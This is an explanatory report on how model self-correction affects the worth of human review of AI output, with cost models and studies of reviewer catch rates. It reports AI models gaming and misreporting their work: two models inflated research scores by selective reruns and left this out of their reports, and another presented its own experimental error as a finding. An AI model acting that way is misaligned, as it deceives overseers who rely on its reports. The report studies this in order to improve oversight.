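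Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on coding and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The models' errors were more inconsistent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Since those questions also tended to be harder, the researchers also compared runs on the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more inconsistent.

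The researchers also tested whether giving a model more time makes it erratic, by changing how much reasoning they allowed. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4. A long run may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, just as long answers in *Medmarks* seemed to be a sign of difficult questions. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they allow more backtracking and error correction, although the companies do not publish how the budgets work.

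Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, inconsistency stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. This difference may explain why Li's results seem to show the opposite. School mathematics was easy for DeepSeek-Chat, which got 94% of the problems right, and the few errors it made remained after three more attempts. The same problems were hard for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which corrected two thirds of its errors when it could keep trying.

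If this explanation is right, it is a problem for the usual plan of cutting review on routine work first. Errors should be rarest there, but those that remain are also the most likely to recur every time.

Repeated sampling exposes inconsistent errors. If a model gets a question wrong in 30% of its runs, five runs have an 83% chance of including both right and wrong answers, and the organisation can see from the disagreement that it should look more closely. The chance that all five are wrong is only 0.2%. Repeated sampling doesn't expose a consistent error, because the five answers agree.

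Combining several runs also reduces inconsistent errors, not just exposes them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. With a group of E runs, the error is therefore

**bias² + variance / E**

For the second agent in the coding example, whose squared bias is 0.04 and variance 0.16, four runs would reduce the error from 0.20 to 0.08, and 16 runs would reduce it to 0.05. More runs could never reduce it below the squared bias of 0.04. A shared blind spot creates the same kind of floor for repeated checks. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database often cannot use this method because it cannot undo the first attempt and try again.

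Consistent errors do more damage than random ones when an organisation uses a model thousands of times. Suppose a model processes 10,000 payments and gets 1,000 of them wrong by $10 each. If each error is as likely to be too high as too low, most cancel out, and the total will typically be wrong by about $300. If the model has misunderstood a tax rule and every error is in the same direction, the total will be wrong by $10,000. However, a reviewer who finds a consistent error once can search for every other case and correct the instructions, while finding one random error doesn't help locate the others.

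*The Hot Mess of AI* probably understates how common consistent errors are in ordinary work, because its main measurements needed tasks with clear targets. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model towards a poorly specified goal, the resulting bias could dominate its errors as the model becomes more capable. Poorly specified requests may have a similar effect. If a customer's instructions leave out a requirement, a capable model could omit it every time.

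### What current models get wrong in real work

The research group Epoch AI has tested the newest models on work its own staff do. In the October test, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

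*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the tasks behind that score if a person had submitted it. Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the two in its title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

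The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only its arithmetic could have missed the mistake, which was in the design of the experiment and the interpretation of the result. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

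Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and had early access to Fable 5.2, describes a similar change in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer "simple errors or hallucinations". He asked it for a fun, engaging version of a famously demanding literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. He and other AI models found no major factual errors, but the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game. The model also gave confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Each problem took only minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but the model found none of them itself. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste. This uncertainty is typical of misread tasks.

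None of these tests compares a model's errors before and after self-correction, so they show which errors remain but not which ones self-correction removed. The tests also drop tasks that a model can do reliably, so the remaining failures will always come from harder work. Hong and colleagues, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. This selection is a reason not to read the results as a case for reviewing everything, since Epoch itself has reduced human work on chart-making by partly automating it.

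Models can do a small but rising share of paid work to a professional standard. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as paid professionals' work on 15.8% of the freelance projects tested, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Fable 5 is older than the models in Epoch's October and November tests.

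In another Epoch test, two models did poorly at inventing a new way of training models, a problem that better self-verification might not solve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this task and let each use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

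Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If a useless method's scores vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above that average by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and only for some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described the new methods at length, although the methods did little and drew on existing work that the reports barely acknowledged.

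Owen and Bye found that both models' records showed they had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but the models carried on. Self-correction requires a model to act on a problem as well as notice it. The reports were misleading mainly because of what they left out, so a reviewer would have had to read the records of the experiments to find the problem. Epoch's researchers ended up checking every result.

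### How fewer errors can leave almost as much harm

An invented example shows how much the mix of errors can matter. A model produces 10,000 outputs with three classes of error: slips (such as a wrong sum), misread tasks and omissions. Self-correction removes 90% of the slips, 20% of the misread tasks and none of the omissions. Each class has a fixed catch rate and a fixed loss, measured in arbitrary units.

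| Error class | Catch rate | Loss per escaped error | Errors before self-correction | Errors after self-correction | Escaped before, all outputs reviewed | Escaped after, all outputs reviewed | Escaped after, random 25% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 90% | 1 | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 62 |
| Misread tasks | 40% | 10 | 150 | 120 | 90 | 72 | 108 |
| Omissions | 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
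| All errors | | | 1,000 | 250 | 210 | 120 | 217.5 |
| Total loss | | | 4,800 if none reviewed | 3,780 if none reviewed | 2,980 | 2,728 | 3,517 |

Self-correction reduces the number of errors by 75%. When every output is reviewed, the number of errors that escape review falls by 43%, from 210 to 120, but the loss they cause falls by only 8%, from 2,980 to 2,728. Most of the loss comes from omissions, which self-correction did not affect.

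The second and third premises of the argument for less review both fail here. Slips fall from 80% of the errors to 32%, and this shift alone raises the average loss per unreviewed error from 4.8 to 15.1 and lowers the average catch rate from 79% to 52%, although no error has become more harmful or harder to catch.

Reviewers still find ten omissions, but the total they find has fallen from 790 errors to 130, so their work would seem to them much less necessary. Of the 660 errors that have disappeared from their records, 648 were slips, worth 1 unit each.

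If the organisation responds by reviewing a random quarter of the outputs, the loss rises 18%, from 2,980 before self-correction to 3,517, even though the model now makes a quarter as many errors. To keep the loss at 2,980, the organisation would have to review about 76% of outputs.

This result depends heavily on omissions, the rarest class of error. If self-correction had also removed half of them, reviewing a random quarter of outputs would leave a loss of about 2,330, well below the old level. The two cases differ by 25 errors in 10,000 outputs. Reviewers who catch a fifth of omissions would find only five of them even if they read every output, so an ordinary count of the errors found would hardly distinguish the two cases.

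Cutting review may still be worthwhile despite the larger loss, because review also costs money. Before self-correction, reviewing everything reduced the loss from 4,800 to 2,980, or 0.182 per output. After self-correction, it reduces the loss from 3,780 to 2,728, or 0.105 per output. If each review costs 0.15, reviewing everything was worth the cost before self-correction but no longer is. Cutting review to 25% of outputs saves 1,125 in review costs and adds 789 in losses, a net gain of 336 for the organisation, provided that its figures include the losses that fall on other people. If each review costs 0.10, the same cut saves only 750 and still adds 789 in losses, so the organisation should keep reviewing everything.

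## How well do people catch the errors that remain?

That example used invented catch rates. Real ones are hard to obtain, because measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires knowing where the errors are. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments with known answers, though few of these experiments involve the kind of work an organisation would send for review.

### People and models make different mistakes

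Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying, and also answered factual questions. The researchers compared the most common answer among three raters with Claude Sonnet's answer, which the raters did not see.

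| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong (12.7 out of 34.7). This is the study's closest equivalent to a catch rate, although the raters answered questions from scratch instead of reviewing a finished answer.

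A second model would have added less than people. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, while the correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60. A correlation of 0 means that errors coincide no more often than chance. On the items held back for testing, someone who always knew which of two answers to trust would have scored 78% to 79% by choosing between people and one of the models, and 74.9% by choosing between the two models. The study compared only one pair of models, so a second model that differed more from the first might do better.

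But nobody knows in advance which answer to trust, and letting people overrule the model in every case would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. People would have corrected 36.7% of the model's wrong answers and made 23.7% of its right ones wrong, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. By the earlier formula for revision, overruling at that ratio helps only if the model is right less than 61% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same two rates would lower accuracy to about 74%.

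Reviewers who check a model's answer will probably change fewer correct answers to wrong ones than reviewers who substitute their own. An organisation would still benefit from treating a reviewer's disagreement as a reason to recheck the answer, and from asking the reviewer to identify a specific error before changing it.

Shi and colleagues tried to automate the choice between a person's answer and a model's, mostly by comparing their confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

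The percentages themselves do not apply to ordinary work. The researchers wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Most organisations would not use a model that was wrong a third of the time, and many would have specialists review a model's work.

### When reviewers see the model's answer

Most reviewers read the model's answer before forming their own view. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over one's own correct judgement. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help that could have this effect. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

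| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Partly completed task from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but about two fifths of the useful corrections were lost. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy might conclude that Gemini's help had improved its reviewers. The loss could be serious for safety work. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

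Raters still missed errors when they were offered alternative answers. Sonnet's candidates appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so raters could not defer to its first choice. But on a set of questions about lying, when that first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The wrong answer may have appealed to people for the same reasons that the model ranked it first. Gemini's help often left raters little to judge independently. On one set of cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

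These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited raters for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. The helpers also lacked web search, which the comparison models had on two of the datasets. On one of those datasets, Sonnet's candidates lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps because the candidates were poor. On a dataset about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

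### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Self-correction may also lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors, because it makes errors rarer. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

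Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers among real screening cases, where 1% of patients had cancer, but found the same cancers in a laboratory set where half did. The two settings differed in other ways, but the researchers argue that the clinicians should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

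*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from other items, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The true average may be lower, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

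An invented reviewer shows how a higher threshold lowers the catch rate. Suppose that each output arouses some level of suspicion, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for right outputs and 2 for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects every output above a threshold. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistaken verdicts is

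**1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)**

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive and diligent in all three rows. When almost everything is right, most suspicions are false alarms, so it makes sense to ignore the weaker ones if a false alarm is as bad as a missed error. If a missed error is 50 times as bad, the best threshold at a 1% error rate falls to about 1.3, and the catch rate rises to about 74%. Real people shift their thresholds less than this model predicts. Caruso and colleagues describe miss rates that typically rise from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

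Fewer errors can escape even when people catch a smaller share of them. If people miss 10% of targets when half the bags contain one, a fourfold rise in the miss rate would mean missing 40% when only 1% of bags contain one. Out of 10,000 bags, they would miss 500 of 5,000 targets in the first case and 40 of 100 in the second. Missed targets become 12.5 times rarer, though targets themselves become 50 times rarer. The low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a better model, but in this example most of the benefit remains.

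Applying this effect to people who review AI output is an inference. Looking for a knife in an X-ray differs from looking for a missing requirement in a contract, and even in visual search the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold shifted more when they learned after every item whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI output seldom get feedback this quickly, so their threshold may rise less.

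In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way as targets become rare, and start to count milder cases as examples of what they are looking for. A code reviewer might similarly start to report matters of taste as faults once real faults became rare. The reviewer would then leave many comments but might not catch more of the serious errors.

Falling vigilance is a related but separate problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments ask people to watch for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. Those experiments are therefore a better guide to someone watching an agent act in real time than to someone reading a finished pull request, who is more likely to stop looking too soon.

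### Doctors, developers and scientists as reviewers

Doctors can be effective reviewers when errors are common. According to *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in health care, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review warns that doctors may find omissions harder to spot, although the study of doctors that Fox and colleagues cited suggests otherwise.

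Doctors also differ widely in how often they correct AI-written notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners that included 141 users of AI note-taking tools, 44% of users reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. About 41% said they corrected nearly every note, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These answers don't give a catch rate, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. In its survey of 1,503 American adults, about three quarters of those asked about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time.

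*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on developers. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

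Review changed a great deal over the period. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. If the changes in volume and review cover the same period, the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

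A steady reversion rate is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. But someone has to notice a faulty change before reversing it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the team notices and reverses 10 of them. Later, 200 of 2,000 changes are faulty, but people read less of the code and reverse only 20. The reversion rate is 1% both times, even though the error rate has doubled from 5% to 10% and the share of faulty changes that people catch has fallen from a fifth to a tenth.

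The rate also doesn't count faults that developers repair with a new change, or code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or bugs in the new AI-written code. In a separate check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

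Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code, either. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval and merging. Scrutiny declined across the whole company, and the growing volume of code probably explains much of the decline.

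The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. The code may have had fewer faults, but the decline for both kinds of change suggests that reviewers also had less time.

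Scientists working alongside agents have left a fuller record of how they corrected errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed a team of AI agents that controlled X-ray experiments on tiny crystals, in three sessions totaling more than 50 hours. The researchers then used language models to trace each recorded correction from the wrong claim to the message that caught it and then to the repair. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

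This is evidence that a second participant often helps correct an error, but that participant could have been another agent. The percentage does not show how many errors would have survived without the scientist, and the record contains only errors that someone eventually caught.

### Are poor reviewers a reason to drop review?

If reviewers miss most errors, an organisation might reasonably ask why it should pay them. The cost formula partly supports this objection, because a review is worth less when the catch rate is lower. An approval from someone who hasn't read the change may be worse than none, because it costs money and gives others false confidence. An organisation that drops such approvals loses little except a named person to hold responsible.

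Review can still be worth paying for when reviewers catch few errors, if those errors are costly. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an error that would cost $10,000, and reviewers catch 20% of them. Each review prevents $20 of loss on average, so an $8 review pays for itself. If the errors were equally common but cost only $100 each, reviewers who caught 90% of them would prevent only $0.90 of loss per review. An organisation therefore can't judge its reviewers by their average catch rate, which depends mainly on the most common kinds of error.

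Another problem with the objection is that the catch rate may not be fixed. In Shi and colleagues' study, people's accuracy on the model's mistakes was 36.7% or 20.6%, depending on what the researchers showed them. If part of that gap comes from how people review, an organisation with poor results should compare dropping review with improving it. Replacing people with a second model would also lose much of the independent information that people provide, if the correlations of 0.41 and 0.60 are typical.

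### Changes that could raise the catch rate

One easy change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. This should preserve the corrections that people stopped making when Shi and colleagues gave them help, although Shi and colleagues only recommend the method for future tests and did not try it. It suits short decisions, such as whether a plan is safe, better than large pieces of work. Writing a whole program to review one is impractical, but a reviewer could list what a change needs to do before opening it. The list would also help them notice anything the change leaves out.

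Reviewers may do better when they see the model's sources without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Explanations, by contrast, can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. A reasoning model's working mixes evidence with persuasion, so an organisation might show reviewers the test results and source passages first, and the model's argument later or not at all.

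Complete records help for a similar reason. Luthra and colleagues cite research in which auditors often could not detect failures in AI-run science when they had only the finished paper, but did much better when they also had the code and the full record of the work. Epoch AI's researchers needed the models' records to uncover the repeated training runs.

Planted errors, which make rare faults seem more common, have stronger experimental support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, which raised the share with a T to 25%. They told participants afterwards where the T was in these added displays. Participants found more of the Ts in the real displays,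 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The planted targets had to resemble the real ones to help. When participants looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes and did not make them search more thoroughly. If the same applies to reviewing AI output, planting wrong sums would train reviewers to find wrong sums, which self-correction already removes. An organisation would have to plant misread requirements and omissions instead, and remove them before anyone used the output.

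Airports already project false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. But the breast-screening study that described Wolfe's result found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also increased false alarms, and a reviewer of AI output would have to spend time checking each one.

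Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that failed to remove the effect, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of a display they had not looked at. Results for having two people search are mixed. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, whether or not they thought a target was present, did eliminate the effect. However, it returned when people then had to decide whether that item was really a target. A code reviewer could name the riskiest line in every change, but someone would still have to decide what to do about it.

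Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. An employer could give more credit for finding one serious omission than for finding many slips.

Reducing workloads is a natural response to what happened at He and colleagues' company, where each reviewer's load doubled but the number of reviews with comments did not. The study did not test whether a lighter load would raise the catch rate. With the same staff, a reviewer who examines half as many changes has to catch twice the share of errors to find as many as before. That is impossible if the catch rate is already above 50%, unless the reviewer can choose the changes that are most likely to contain errors or where an error would do the most harm.

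## How much review is worth paying for?

When reviewers cannot examine every output closely, an organisation has to choose which ones to review. It can compare the loss a review would prevent with the cost of the review, and use the same comparison to decide how long a reviewer should spend on each output.

### The expected-loss rule

The simplest rule applies the earlier cost formula to a single output that has a probability p of containing an error. With d, L and h again standing for the catch rate, the loss from an escaped error and the cost of a review, the review is worth paying for when

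**pdL > h**

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, puts the rule in terms of confidence. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, and it treats each field, such as an amount or an account number, separately. Let q be the probability that the software read a field correctly, and u the probability that the field is wrong after review. Accepting the field has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs h + uL. Review is therefore cheaper when

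**q < 1 − u − h/L**

The two forms agree if u = p(1 − d), but u can also include mistakes the reviewer introduces. In this invented example, a review costs $2 and leaves 0.5% of fields wrong.

| Field | Loss from an error | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Internal note | $1 | Never worth reviewing |
| Item description | $20 | 89.5% |
| Invoice total | $1,000 | 99.3% |
| Bank account number | $50,000 | 99.5% |

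No single threshold suits all four fields. If the organisation reviewed everything below 95% confidence, it would spend $2 reviewing an item description at 92% to prevent $1.50 of loss. It would also accept an invoice total at 97%, with an expected loss of $30, when a review would cut the total cost to $7.

In this example, the threshold never exceeds 99.5%, however large the loss, because reviewers leave 0.5% of fields wrong. If a model is more accurate than that, review would add more errors than it removes. This is a legitimate argument for less review of very accurate models, but it depends on how often reviewers change right answers to wrong ones, which an organisation would have to measure.

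The rule also needs a calibrated confidence score for the whole decision, because software can read every digit of an amount with high confidence and still record a payment as a receipt. Lonkar gives no data on how well the rule works in practice. The confidence studies described earlier suggest that many models' scores would need correcting before the rule could use them.

### How long to check

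The expected-loss rule assumes a fixed cost per review, but a reviewer can glance at an output or spend an hour on it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best checking time with a model from the theory of searching for lost or hidden objects.

In this model, an output contains at most one error that matters, with probability p. If there is an error, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it. A reviewer who has found nothing so far has the same chance of finding the error in the next minute as at the start, so the chance of having missed it after t minutes is e^(−t/κ), where e is about 2.718. Repairing the error takes ρ minutes if the reviewer finds it, and missing it loses L minutes.

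Another minute of checking costs one minute. It finds a remaining error with a probability of about 1/κ, and each error found saves L − ρ minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending as long as

**p·e^(−t/κ) × (L − ρ)/κ > 1**

The first part, p·e^(−t/κ), is the probability that an error is present and the reviewer has not found it. Checking should stop when this falls to a threshold, p*:

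**p\* = κ/(L − ρ)**

If p is below p* to begin with, checking never pays. If it is above, the best checking time is

**t = κ ln(p/p\*)**

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should check each output for 12.3 minutes. If self-correction lowers the error rate to 2.5%, the best checking time falls to 5.4 minutes.

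In both cases, 0.85% of outputs have an error that escapes review. The reviewer stops when the remaining risk reaches the threshold, whatever the initial risk, so a better model saves review time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Escaped errors become rarer only once the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%, when the reviewer can skip review entirely.

Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 2.3κ minutes of checking, or 11.5 minutes here, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. If the stakes were high enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would save as much time as going from 90% to 99%.

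### When the remaining errors are harder to find

The example so far assumes self-correction leaves errors as easy to find as before. If the remaining errors take 12 minutes to find, the threshold rises to 2.03% and the best checking time falls to 2.5 minutes. The last column of this table is the total expected minutes spent on checking, repairs and the consequences of escaped errors.

| Error rate | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Outputs with an escaped error | Total cost per output |
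|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 2.5% | 5 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 66% | 0.85% | 10.7 minutes |
| 2.5% | 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 19% | 2.03% | 14.7 minutes |
| 2.5% | 2 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 86% | 0.34% | 6.2 minutes |

The model in the third row makes a quarter as many errors as the one in the first, yet more than twice as many escape review. The reviewer is right to spend less time checking, because each minute now catches so few errors, and the total time lost falls from 18.3 to 14.7 minutes. But the part caused by escaped errors rises from 5.1 to 12.2 minutes. If users bear that part, they are worse off with the better model, while the organisation saves time.

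The organisation could protect users by keeping the old checking time of 12.3 minutes. About 0.9% of outputs would then have an escaped error, close to the original level, at a total cost of 17.9 minutes. Making errors easier to find would work better. Cutting the average time to find one from 12 minutes back to 5 would reduce both the escaped errors and the total cost. Reviewers would check for 5.4 minutes instead of 2.5, because checking would be worth more. If errors took only 2 minutes to find, escaped errors would fall below their original level and the total cost would be 6.2 minutes.

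Some evidence suggests that people check more usefully when outputs direct them to the doubtful parts. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty marked on specific relationships asserted in an answer clicked on source links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones. They also did about twice as many web searches for wrong answers as for right ones. Participants who saw no uncertainty markings, or saw them on individual words or parts of words, checked right and wrong answers at similar rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

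Reading faster does not help with errors that a reviewer cannot find by reading. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) independently derives the same kind of threshold and allows for a share of errors that no amount of review removes. Suppose that 1% of outputs have an error of that kind and another 1.5% have one that takes 5 minutes to find. Only the second kind justifies checking. It justifies 2.9 minutes, after which 1.85% of outputs still have an error. An omission that leaves no trace in the output could belong to the first kind until the reviewer has a list of requirements to check the output against.

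We do not know how far the 12-minute example applies to real self-correction. The studies described earlier give reason to expect that the remaining errors are harder for models to recognise, but none measured how long people take to find them.

### Trusting too much and too little

Reviewers have to act on what they believe the error rate to be. Suppose they believe it is m times lower than it really is, but still high enough to justify some checking. They stop κ ln m minutes early, and m times as many errors escape. Lijo shows that the net loss per output is

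**κ(m − 1 − ln m)**

The last term is the checking time saved. The m − 1 comes from the additional escaped errors, which make up (m − 1)p* of outputs and cost L − ρ each. Since p*(L − ρ) equals κ, their total cost is κ(m − 1).

With κ at 5 minutes and a true error rate of 10%, trusting the model ten times too much loses 33.5 minutes per output once escaped errors are counted, although it appears to save about 12. Trusting it ten times too little loses only 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust the model too little than too much.

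That advice is less sound for accurate models. If the true error rate is 2.5%, a reviewer who trusts the model ten times too much will not check at all, which limits the loss to 4.3 minutes. A reviewer who trusts it ten times too little loses 7 minutes. With these figures, too little trust loses less time than too much only when the error rate is above about 3.1%, though too little trust always lets fewer errors reach users.

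Self-correction could worsen results even as it improves the model, if it makes reviewers trust the model too much. Suppose it lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%, but persuasive reasoning convinces reviewers that the rate is 2%. They check each output for 4.3 minutes and miss errors in 3.4% of outputs, four times as many as before. The total time per output, including time lost to missed errors, rises from 18.3 to 25.1 minutes.

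Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each brief. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

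In one test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a planted wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Using the stated time values, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes per brief.

Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures remained in 17.5% of the briefs. In all three versions of the test, the reviewer corrected a planted error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the problem was that it checked too little.

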